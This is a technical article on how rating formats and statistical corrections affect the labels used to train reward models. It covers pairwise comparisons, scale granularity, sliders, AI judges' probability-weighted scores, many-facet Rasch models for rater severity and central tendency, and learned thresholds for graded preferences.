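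Unlike average scores, comparisons can also form cycles. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model has to give each response a single number, so if it is fitted to all these judgements, it gives all three responses the same reward. If the developer collected only the comparisons of A with B and B with C, the model would rank A first and C last, although most raters prefer C to A.

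Random errors produce cycles as well. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair among three equally good responses would create a cycle 25% of the time. With four responses and six coin tosses, two or more responses would tie for the most wins half the time, even though the judge never called a pair tied.

Comparing every pair also costs more than rating each response. Five responses need five ratings but ten comparisons, or twenty if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. Ranking the whole group is cheaper because one answer implies the result of every pair, and in Yu's test the rankings were nearly as accurate as direct comparisons.

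## Do finer or continuous scales help?

Comparisons avoid much of the rounding in ratings, but they can cost more and they leave rewards without a fixed zero. A developer could instead keep pointwise ratings and use a finer scale, which can mean three things. Adding categories divides the same range into smaller steps. A slider, or a line to mark, removes the steps. Widening the numeric range, for example from 0–5 to 0–100, changes only the labels if raters could already write 4.5 instead of 90.

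### Ties, ceilings and caution

The threshold model gives a rough idea of what each change can do. Suppose a slider covers the same range as the five evenly spaced categories used earlier, so that each fifth of its length matches one category. The slider then runs from −2.5 to 2.5 in latent quality, and raters place any impression outside that range at the nearer end. The table shows the results when one rater scores a response of quality 2 and another scores a response of quality 3.

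| Scale | Ties | Better response wins, with random tie-breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Five categories | 66% | 62% |
| Ten categories over the same range | 45% | 68% |
| Slider over the same range | 21% | 73% |
| Five categories plus two above the old 5 | 22% | 74% |

Smaller steps reduce ties, but even a continuous slider leaves a fifth of the pairs tied, because both impressions lie beyond its end. Adding two categories at the top of the scale works about as well as the slider, even though the steps stay the same size. Finer steps help little in the middle of the scale, where five categories already do almost as well as comparing the raw impressions.

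A 100-point scale has the same ceiling as a 5-point scale if the top score on both means "excellent". To raise the ceiling, the developer has to give the top score a more demanding description, such as "as good as the best expert could write".

Finer and continuous scales don't remove a rater's caution. Someone who moves every score halfway to the middle will still turn a deserved 100 into a 75 on a 0–100 slider. But a finer scale can preserve differences between responses that a coarser one would lose. On a five-point scale, the same habit shrinks a deserved 4 and 5 to 3.5 and 4, and a rater who rounds up gives both responses a 4. On a slider they stay at 3.5 and 4, and the developer can rescale the gap if it stands out from the rater's errors in placing the slider. Similarly, a rater who refuses to use the end categories has only three left out of five, but nine out of eleven.

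### How many steps can people use?

Extra categories help only if raters can tell them apart. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes an influential review by Cox, who framed the number of categories as a trade-off: finer scales can carry more information, but they add random error when raters can't use the extra steps consistently. Cox found no single best number for all purposes, though he advised against two or three options and saw little benefit beyond nine.

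Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, compared scales of different lengths using 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester. Each person rated five aspects of a shop or restaurant they had visited, such as how prompt the service was. They answered the same questions on eleven scales in random order, ten with 2 to 11 categories and one with 101 points. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the whole questionnaire. The table shows how well the two sets of answers correlated, and how people rated some of the scales themselves from 0 to 100.

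| Categories | Correlation with retest | Ease of use | Let me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 81 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 84 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 81 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74 | 79 |

People found the 101-point scale the hardest to use but the best for expressing their feelings. Its retest correlation was significantly lower than those of the eight- and nine-point scales, while the five- and nine-point scales did not differ significantly. The lower correlation may come partly from the response format, because people wrote down a number on the 101-point scale but circled one on the others.

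In a larger experiment, very fine scales did best. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 Taiwanese junior high school students a career interest questionnaire with ten questions for each of six types of interest. The ten response formats ranged from a five-point scale to a visual analogue scale. Each class used two or three formats, and neighbouring groups shared one so that the researchers could link the results.

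The researchers measured reliability as the share of variation in students' estimated interests that was not estimation error. Averaged over the six interests, reliability was 0.72 with five points, 0.80 with seven, 0.83 with both nine and 20, 0.87 with 101, and 0.88 with the continuous line. They estimated that the gains slowed sharply at about 7.6 options.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Preston and Colman also measured how consistent people's answers were across questions, which is closer to what Yang and colleagues measured. On that measure, the 101-point scale scored 0.85, the same as the scales with seven to ten categories. Its weakness appeared only when people repeated the questionnaire weeks later, which the Taiwanese students did not do.

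### Telling people apart or telling responses apart

Both studies measured how well a scale distinguishes the people who fill it in, but a reward model needs ratings that distinguish responses. A finer scale could distinguish people better without distinguishing responses any better. For example, a student who likes the ends of the scale may mark all ten questions near the ends, which makes the answers more consistent. In reward data, the same habit is an unwanted difference between raters.

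*Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a study of job satisfaction surveys, warns that people's habits in using a rating scale can inflate reliability. It cites research in which these habits accounted for up to a quarter of the variation in scores. More steps give people more room to use the scale in their own way, and in a 1994 comparison by Chang, also cited in the study, habits made up a larger share of the variation on a six-point scale than on a four-point one.

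Finer scales still have an advantage after researchers correct for these habits, however. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* reports corrected reliability on a wellbeing questionnaire of 0.64 to 0.67 with four points and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven. Four points is very coarse, so this doesn't show how much a developer would gain by replacing a five- or seven-point scale.

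A finer scale also matters less when each score combines several answers. *Comparison of two rating scales with the orofacial esthetic scale* merged eleven response points into five on a seven-question form about the appearance of the face and teeth. Reliability hardly fell, although the answers lost some information. In simulations of 200 people, Yang and colleagues found that moving from three options to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.856 with 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 with 61.

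In reward data, using more raters per response is the closest equivalent to asking more questions. A finer scale should therefore help most when each response gets a single score. With many raters, the average score can already take many values, provided the raters' impressions vary enough to fall in different categories.

### Sliders can create their own bunching

Evaluations of generated text also give some support to finer scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites *RankME* (Novikova and colleagues, 2018) among the evidence that people rate such text more consistently on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse Likert-type or yes-or-no ones. Raters can still be consistent about the wrong thing, such as preferring longer text.

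A slider's starting position can affect the scores. If the handle starts at 50, raters may adjust from that number before they have formed a judgement, and not move far enough. If a rater skips the question, the slider also records a 50 that looks like a rating of "mediocre". A line that stays blank until the rater clicks avoids both problems.

A scale of 0 to 100 can still be coarse in practice if raters favor round numbers. It has 11 categories if they use only multiples of 10, and 21 if they use only multiples of 5. AI judges can do something similar, as GPT-5 did when it used roughly 20 distinct values on such a scale, described earlier. Hiding the number from human raters removes one reason to stop at 70 or 80, though they may still aim for the ends, the middle or any marks along the line.

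### A slider between two robot movements

A slider can also record a comparison. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two videos of a robot arm serving a drink and asked which movement they preferred. In one format, people chose the first, the second or "about equal". In the other, they moved a 21-position slider between the two videos, from −1 to 1, to show how strongly they preferred one.

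The learning method assumes that each person's slider position depends on the difference between the two rewards, $r_P - r_Q$:

$$\psi = \frac{r_P - r_Q}{\alpha\delta}, \qquad \text{limited to between } -1 \text{ and } 1$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two movements, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $\delta$ at which the person pushes the slider all the way. Suppose $\delta$ is 10. A person with $\alpha = 1$ answers a difference of 4 with 0.4 and a difference of 8 with 0.8. A person with $\alpha = 0.5$ answers the same differences with 0.8 and 1. The first person's answers stay closer to the middle but preserve every difference, while the second person gives the same answer, 1, to differences of 8 and 10. The method estimates $\alpha$ along with the person's preferences, so it doesn't treat a cautious user as indifferent.

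Wilde and colleagues ran two studies, with 18 and 14 participants. Each person answered ten questions in each format. The researchers then used log-likelihood (closer to zero is better) to measure how well the learned preferences predicted ten further slider answers.

| Result | Slider | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, random questions | −36.2 | −51.2 |
| Prediction, questions chosen to be informative | −28.8 | −46.0 |
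| Ease of use out of 5, first study | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Ease of use out of 5, second study | 3.6 | 4.6 |

If the logarithms are natural, these gaps mean that the preferences learned from the slider gave each new answer roughly five times the probability. Testing on slider answers might favour training on slider answers, so the researchers also tested on a mixture of both formats, using the first study's data. The slider still did significantly better.

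However, the slider didn't clearly teach the robot a better movement. People rated the learned movement 3.6 out of 5 with the slider and 3.9 without it when the questions were random, and 4.5 and 4.2 when they were informative. Neither difference was significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good movement in such a simple task, and that the slider mainly helped the robot predict people's opinions of other movements. Participants also found the slider harder to use and no more expressive.

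In a pilot with three people, the error that best fitted their slider answers had a standard deviation of 0.35, or more than three of the slider's steps. Some of that may reflect a poor model of their preferences. Even so, a rough indication of how much people preferred one movement over the other must have been enough for the slider to improve on a choice among three options.

### Does it matter if the scale ends at 5, 10 or 100?

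The largest number on a scale can matter even when raters can choose any value between the endpoints. The literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* cites work by Saris and Gallhofer that found this effect on continuous survey scales.

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could use fractions on all three scales. The students used the different scales in separate sessions about a week or more apart.

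The researchers separately averaged the students' and the AI judges' scores for each item, then compared the two sets of averages with an intraclass correlation. This correlation equals 1 when the averages are identical, and falls if one group scores consistently higher or spreads its scores less widely, even if both rank the items in the same order.

| Scale | Agreement between people and AI | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
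|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Overall agreement was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, so it did not fall steadily as the range widened. The best scale also depended on the task. For ratings of sentence similarity, agreement was highest on 0–100, at 0.928. On MT-Bench, which is closest to the chatbot responses that reward models score, it was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100. These differences are uncertain because each benchmark had only 25 items.

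The experiment measures how closely people and AI judges agree, not how well either can separate two similar responses. If both groups give a 4 to both a good answer and a slightly better one, they agree perfectly and the difference is lost. Items that are easy to tell apart, such as hateful and harmless sentences, also raise the overall figures. The result is a reason to prefer 0–5 when AI scores have to stand in for human scores, but it provides little evidence about which scale would give a reward model the best labels.

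Li and colleagues also converted each AI judge's scores on the three scales to a range of 0 to 1 and measured how well they agreed with each other. Average agreement was about 0.95 for judging toxic text but 0.74 on MT-Bench, so changing the range on MT-Bench changed the judgments as well as the units. Some of the disagreement may be variation between runs, because the judges ran at temperature 1, which makes their answers partly random.

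### Using the judge's probabilities

An AI judge can give finer scores without a new scale. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible one. The usual method keeps only the most likely score, often called the hard score. The soft score is the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k k \, p_k$$

If a judge puts 60% probability on a score of 4 and 40% on 5, the soft score is 4.4. If it puts 90% on 4 and 10% on 5, the soft score is 4.1. Both hard scores are 4, so the soft scores break the tie.

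Soft scores, which average the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, bring back the pull towards the middle that Douven described in unsure human raters. A judge that puts 70% on 5, 20% on 4 and 10% on 3 gives a hard score of 5, the most likely score, but a soft score of 4.6. The soft score can reach 5 only if the judge is certain. Differences in certainty can also change how answers rank. If the judge puts 60% on 5, 20% on 4 and 20% on 2 for a difficult proof, the hard score is 5 but the soft score is 4.2, so the proof ranks below an answer with a hard score of 4 and a soft score of 4.4. This order is right if the probabilities are accurate and the steps between scores are equal. But if the judge is just worse at reading proofs, good proofs will get scores that are too low. Unlike with human ratings, the developer can look at the probabilities and see that doubt lowered the score.

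*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested soft scores with small open models on tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and translation, using ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100. Soft scores correlated better with human scores than hard scores did in most of the runs where both correlations could be calculated. That count leaves out runs in which a judge gave every item the same hard score, because correlation is undefined when one variable is constant. It may therefore understate the advantage of soft scores where crowding was worst.

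Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, each of the five ranges was best at least once. Even for a single judge, the better range can depend on the task. Gemma-2-9B's rank correlation with human scores on HelpSteer2 was higher with a 1–5 scale than with a 1–10 scale (0.409 vs. 0.385), but for translations it was lower (0.141 vs. 0.180).

A developer can choose the range by testing each option on some human-scored items, but this helped only a little. Across 24 combinations, the settings chosen this way had an average correlation of 0.187 on new items, compared with 0.181 for always using soft scores on 1–10 and 0.149 for soft scores on 1–5. Choosing with hindsight would have given 0.257. All of these correlations are low, and reading a judge's scores more finely can't help if the judge is unable to assess the items.

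Soft scores still discard some of the information in a judge's probabilities. On a three-point scale, a judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 3 has a soft score of 2, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 2. Liu and colleagues tested how much this information helps by training versions of JudgeMoE, a small model that combines the scores of six judges, on different inputs. Its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.263 with only hard scores, 0.310 with only soft scores, and 0.367 with both. Adding further summaries of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised it to 0.378. That last gain was not statistically significant, so most of the improvement came from keeping the soft score alongside the hard one.

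## Can the distortion be corrected after the ratings are collected?

Once ratings are collected, the rating format is fixed, so developers can only adjust the scores or change how a reward model learns from them. Correcting individual raters' scores also requires knowing who gave each one, which a dataset of averages doesn't record.

### Rescaling each rater

The simplest correction gives every rater the same mean and spread. The developer subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, then divides the results by the rater's standard deviation. Suppose two raters score the same three responses on a five-point scale. One gives 1, 3 and 5, and the other, who avoids the ends, gives 2, 3 and 4. Both average 3, with standard deviations of 1.63 and 0.82. After rescaling, both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

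Now suppose the raters score different responses and neither is biased. The first rater's responses deserve 1, 3 and 5, and the second's deserve 2, 3 and 4. The scores are the same as before, so rescaling has the same effect and gives a response that deserves a 4 the same score as one that deserves a 5.

Rescaling causes larger errors when raters' batches differ in average quality. If one rater correctly scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another correctly scores three others 3, 4 and 5, rescaling turns the first rater's 3 into 1.22 and the second rater's 3 into −1.22, even though those two responses are equally good.

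Random assignment makes the batches alike on average, but small batches still differ by chance. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the average of a random batch of 20 responses is typically off by 0.22, and the average of a batch of 200 by 0.07. Rescaling is therefore safest for raters who have each scored hundreds of randomly chosen responses. Rescaling can't change which of two responses a single rater scored higher.

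### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have a similar problem when different examiners mark different essays. One widely used solution is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the responses and the severity of the raters together:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the chance that a rater gives a response the score $k$ on some criterion. The response's latent quality is $\theta$, the criterion's difficulty is $\delta$, the rater's severity is $\rho$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between scores $k-1$ and $k$. The left side is the log odds of score $k$ over score $k-1$. Suppose a response has quality 1, and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold between 3 and 4 are both 0. If the rater's severity is 0.5, the log odds are 0.5, so a 4 is 1.65 times as likely as a 3. If the severity is 1.5, the log odds are −0.5, so a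 3 is 1.65 times as likely as a 4.

The model can separate a harsh rater from a weak batch because some responses are scored by more than one rater. If one rater scores lower than another on responses they both scored, the model treats the difference as severity and adjusts the rest of that rater's scores. The raters don't all need to score the same responses, as long as a chain of shared responses connects them. If two groups share no raters or responses, adding 1 to every quality and every severity in one group leaves the fit unchanged, so the model can't compare the groups.

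Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, used 1,805 school essays and 38 raters to measure the error from fitting groups separately. In one test, they put weaker writers in a second group that shared no essays or raters with the first. The second group's average ability was −0.71 when estimated from all the data, but 0.01 when the group was fitted separately. The typical error in a writer's estimated ability was 0.77, nearly as large as the spread of abilities in the group.

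The error fell to 0.43 when the data included ten writers from the first group whose essays both sets of raters had scored. Uto and Aramaki reached 0.45 without any shared essays or raters. They trained a language model to predict writers' ability from the first group's essays, applied it to the second group's, and used the predictions to align the two scales. A developer who buys ratings from two companies would need a similar way to align the scales if the companies used different raters on different responses.

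When the same raters score every response on the same criteria, the Rasch model's estimate of a response's quality depends only on its total score, so the model ranks the responses in the same order as their totals. The model can correct the order only when different raters have scored different responses.

### Severity and centrality need different corrections

The basic model gives each rater a single number, severity, which moves all of that rater's scores in the same direction, but central tendency raises low scores and lowers high ones. The table shows the average scores of three raters on a five-point scale. The ordinary rater has a severity of 0 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The severe rater has the same thresholds and a severity of 1, while the centred rater has a severity of 0 and thresholds twice as far apart.

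| Rater | Quality −2 | Quality 0 | Quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.52 | 3.00 | 4.48 |
| Severe | 1.21 | 2.13 | 3.87 |
| Centred | 2.02 | 3.00 | 3.98 |

No change in severity can turn the ordinary rater's scores into the centred rater's. If a response had a true quality of 2 and only the centred rater had scored it, a basic model that used the ordinary thresholds for everyone would estimate its quality at about 1.1. This would be true however many times that rater scored it. The usual solution is to estimate separate thresholds for each rater.

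Uto and Aramaki also describe a more general model that multiplies the right side of the equation by each rater's consistency. Like a centred rater's, an inconsistent rater's average scores differ less between good and bad responses, but the individual scores are more scattered. In the example above, the centred rater gives a score of 1 or 5 to a response of quality 0 about 2% of the time, and the ordinary rater does so 11% of the time. Halving the ordinary rater's consistency raises that to 22%.

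The general model fitted the essay data best. Giving each rater separate thresholds without also modeling each rater's consistency improved one measure of fit and worsened another. The raters were untrained crowd workers who each scored about 195 essays. With far fewer scores per rater, estimates of several thresholds for each person would be unreliable.

An easier check keeps the basic model and looks at its residuals, the differences between the actual scores and those the model predicts. For each rater, analysts divide the sum of the squared residuals by the sum the model predicts to get a statistic called infit. A value near 1 is normal. A rater who gives nearly everything a 3 can have a value well below 1, because the scores vary less than the model predicts.

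Yang, Zeng and colleagues applied this check to a Chinese test of spoken English in *Interrogating the Construct of PRETCO-Oral* (2022). They identified three raters, with values of 0.55, 0.63 and 0.69, as possibly showing central tendency. All three values were below the stricter of two common cut-offs, 0.7, but above the looser one, 0.5.

Checking for low infit can miss a centred rater when responses vary widely in quality. If the true qualities are known and all equal 0, the centred rater in the table has an expected infit of 0.54. At qualities of −2 and 2, the same rater's scores are wrong by about half a point on average, which makes the residuals too large. With equal numbers of responses at all three qualities, infit is 1.06, which looks normal. Low infit can also mean a rater is unusually consistent.

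### A correction that changed a ranking

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model, with separate thresholds for each rater, to ratings from OpenAI's early research on RLHF. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence, and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

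Most raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Raters 4, 10 and 12 were exceptions and tended to be severe. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources, a sign of central tendency. On summaries that at least two people scored, the weighted kappa for agreement ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

Before the correction, T5, a model trained on examples of news summaries, had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

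The study's design makes this change hard to interpret. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, and severity should have had little effect on the raw ranking. The researchers also fitted the model separately to each source, and could not estimate a version that included source as a term. Separate fits can have different zero points, as Uto and Aramaki's essay groups did, and this may explain part of the new order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept.

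### Putting AI judges on the same scale

The same model can compare AI judges with people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. The questions came from a hate speech questionnaire that thousands of people had already answered. Scales built from the language models' answers and from the human answers ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

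However, the language models didn't use the answer options as ordered steps on the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation. Their estimated thresholds were out of order, so some middle options were never the most likely answer for any comment, which is the opposite of central tendency. For example, if a question with three options has its first threshold at 1 and its second at −1, a comment at 0 gets the middle option 16% of the time and each end option 42% of the time.

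Checking agreement between the models would not have revealed the problem, because they agreed well on the violence question. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring options. The questionnaire's creators had already reduced these three questions to two options each when they analysed the human answers. Merging makes the scale more orderly but discards any information in the distinctions it removes.

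AI judges can also differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the most and least severe judges were 219 points apart, although their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Updating a judge to a newer version moved its scores by up to 133 points.

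Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could fix. In the worst case, a version change made a group's average appear to drop by 133 points, and calibration reduced that drop to 0.1. Calibration did not remove each judge's disagreements with people about particular essays. A constant offset does no harm if one judge scores a whole dataset, but a developer who combines scores from two judges, or two versions of one judge, needs to correct it.

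Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied the disagreements that remain after such a correction. They fitted one Rasch model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 open AI judges, with both groups rating the same 1,600 summaries. The two models' quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. For each summary and criterion, they also calculated how far each group's ratings were, on average, from its model's predictions. These averages had a correlation of only 0.15 between the two groups.

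The AI judges had more trouble than people judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent. All raters in a panel shared one set of thresholds, so some of the residuals may come from differences in how individual raters used the scale. Even so, adjusting an AI panel's scores for severity is unlikely to reproduce the scores people would have given.

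### Training on corrected scores

Uto and Okano (2021), in *Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models*, trained an essay-scoring model on corrected scores. They first estimated each essay's quality using a general Rasch-type model with parameters for each rater's severity, thresholds and consistency. They then trained a language model with squared error to predict that estimate from the essay's text. The language model is much like a regression reward model, except that its training target is an estimated quality instead of an average rating.

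The correction method was tested on ten datasets, each made by keeping one randomly chosen score per essay to imitate a different assignment of raters. Models trained on corrected scores gave more similar predictions across the ten datasets than models trained on raw scores. But the correction used estimates of the raters' habits from the full set of ratings, while the raw-score models had only the one score per essay. More similar predictions also aren't necessarily closer to the truth.

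Correcting for raters' habits does not remove random error. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of essay grades on a 50-point scale. They estimated that raters shifted the typical grade by 2 points and 10% of grades by at least 5. Most of this came from unreliability rather than bias, so collecting more ratings per essay would help more than adjusting for each rater's severity.

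### Learning the spacing of graded comparisons

The margin and scaled losses for graded comparisons set the steps between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in advance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead uses ordinal regression to learn them, applying the threshold model to the difference between two rewards, $d = r_A - r_B$.

Six thresholds divide the possible differences into seven grades, from "B is much better" through "about equal" to "A is much better". If a grade lies between thresholds $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, its chance is

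$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - d)$$

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A's reward is higher by 1. The model gives a 12% chance to "A is much better", 26% to "better", 24% to "slightly better" and 20% to "about equal". The remaining 18% goes to the three grades that favour B. If raters save "much better" for extreme cases, training can move the outer thresholds further from zero instead of shrinking the rewards.

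The researchers tested two losses. The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's grade, so a grade of "better" in the example gives a loss of 1.35. The all-threshold loss adds up a penalty for each threshold, which is small if the difference is well on the correct side and large if it is on the wrong side. For the same grade, this loss is 1.87, and more than half of it comes from the threshold at 1.5, because the difference of 1 is on the wrong side.

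Both losses need regularisation, an extra penalty that keeps the thresholds from growing without limit. Suppose the difference in reward is 2.25, halfway between the thresholds for "better". The chance of that grade is 36%. If training multiplies all the rewards and thresholds by 10, the chance rises to 99.9%, although the order and categories of the responses stay the same. When every training example is in its correct category, the model can always reduce the loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds further. The researchers therefore add a multiple of the squared thresholds to the loss, which also sets the scale of the rewards.

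The experiments used reward models trained from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the likelihood loss, using thresholds symmetric around zero, to the best of three losses that fix the steps in advance: margin, scaled, and one that gives each grade a fixed probability. RM-Bench and RewardBench both test whether a reward model scores the designated response higher.

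| Language model and training data | RewardBench, learned steps | RewardBench, best fixed steps | RM-Bench, learned steps | RM-Bench, best fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 84.3 | 80.2 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
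| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 60.9 |

Learned steps did better than the best fixed loss in seven of the twelve comparisons, a demanding test because a developer wouldn't know in advance which fixed loss would do best. Averaged over the six RewardBench results, learned steps scored 78.5, compared with 76.8 for the scaled loss, the best single alternative. Each result comes from one training run, so the smaller gaps could easily be chance. The all-threshold loss usually did worse than the likelihood loss.

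The method also predicts how strong a preference is. On validation data from HelpSteer3, about 55% of its predictions matched the human grade exactly and about 85% were within one level. On held-out data from HelpSteer2, the figures were 30% and 72.5%. For models trained with the fixed losses and given thresholds afterwards, at most 49% of predictions were within one level. But always answering "about equal" would have been within one level on about 55% of HelpSteer2's pairs, because that share was graded either equal or only slightly different. The method beats that simple rule by about 17 percentage points.

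The paper also reports that learned steps led to fewer and less severe errors than a plain Bradley-Terry model. Wrong choices on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average reward gap in those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is meaningful, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds also limits the size of the rewards, so the two models' rewards may be on different scales.

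In another test, the researchers moved training labels up or down one grade at random. Even when they did this to every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. This shows that the method tolerates small random errors, but central tendency would move every label towards "about equal". Learned thresholds could correct for a shift from "much better" to "better", but if raters turn "slightly better" into "about equal", the label no longer records which response they preferred. The method also learns one set of thresholds for everyone, so it doesn't correct for differences between raters.

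### Learning a range of scores from comparisons

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tries to recover scores from comparisons that have no grades. Like the distributional reward models described earlier, its model predicts a chance for each possible score, here from 1 to 9. It learns these chances by increasing the probability that the preferred response gets the higher score:

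$$P(A \text{ scores higher than } B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} P_A(s)\, P_B(\text{less than } s)$$

If A has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6, while B has equal chances of a 6 and a 5, A scores higher with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They tie the other 20% of the time, which training treats as a failure.

The final reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, using the single most likely score instead lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties. Replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered performance by only 1.1% to 2.1%, so most of the benefit over whole-number scores came from keeping the probabilities.

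The loss also pushes scores towards the ends of the scale. The model can raise the chance that A wins by moving A's score towards 9 and B's towards 1, even if A is only slightly better. As with a Bradley-Terry model, the distance between the two scores may therefore reflect how consistently A wins.

To give the numbers a more definite meaning, the researchers labelled responses as bad, normal or good and trained the model to score them 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. This cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right. Average results on four benchmarks changed by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. The labels separated 100 clearly good responses from 100 clearly bad ones, but that test doesn't show whether the model scores middling responses correctly.

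### What no correction can recover

If every rater gives two responses a 5, rescaling the ratings can't separate them. The Rasch model also estimates the same quality for both if the same people rated them. To separate them, a developer needs new information, such as a direct comparison or a rating on a scale with a higher maximum.

A habit all the raters share is also hard to detect. The Rasch model measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so if everyone scores one point too low, nobody appears severe. If everyone avoids 1s and 5s, the raters may be cautious or the responses may all be average. A developer can tell which is true by asking the raters to score responses whose quality is already known, including some that clearly deserve a 1 or a 5.

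Stretching scores can also make equally good responses look different. Suppose ten responses are equally good, but random error makes a judge's scores for them differ by a few hundredths of a point. Rescaling those scores to a standard deviation of 1 puts the highest and lowest about three units apart. A developer can check for this by having the judge score the same responses again. The responses should stay in mostly the same order if the differences are real, but not if they come from random error.
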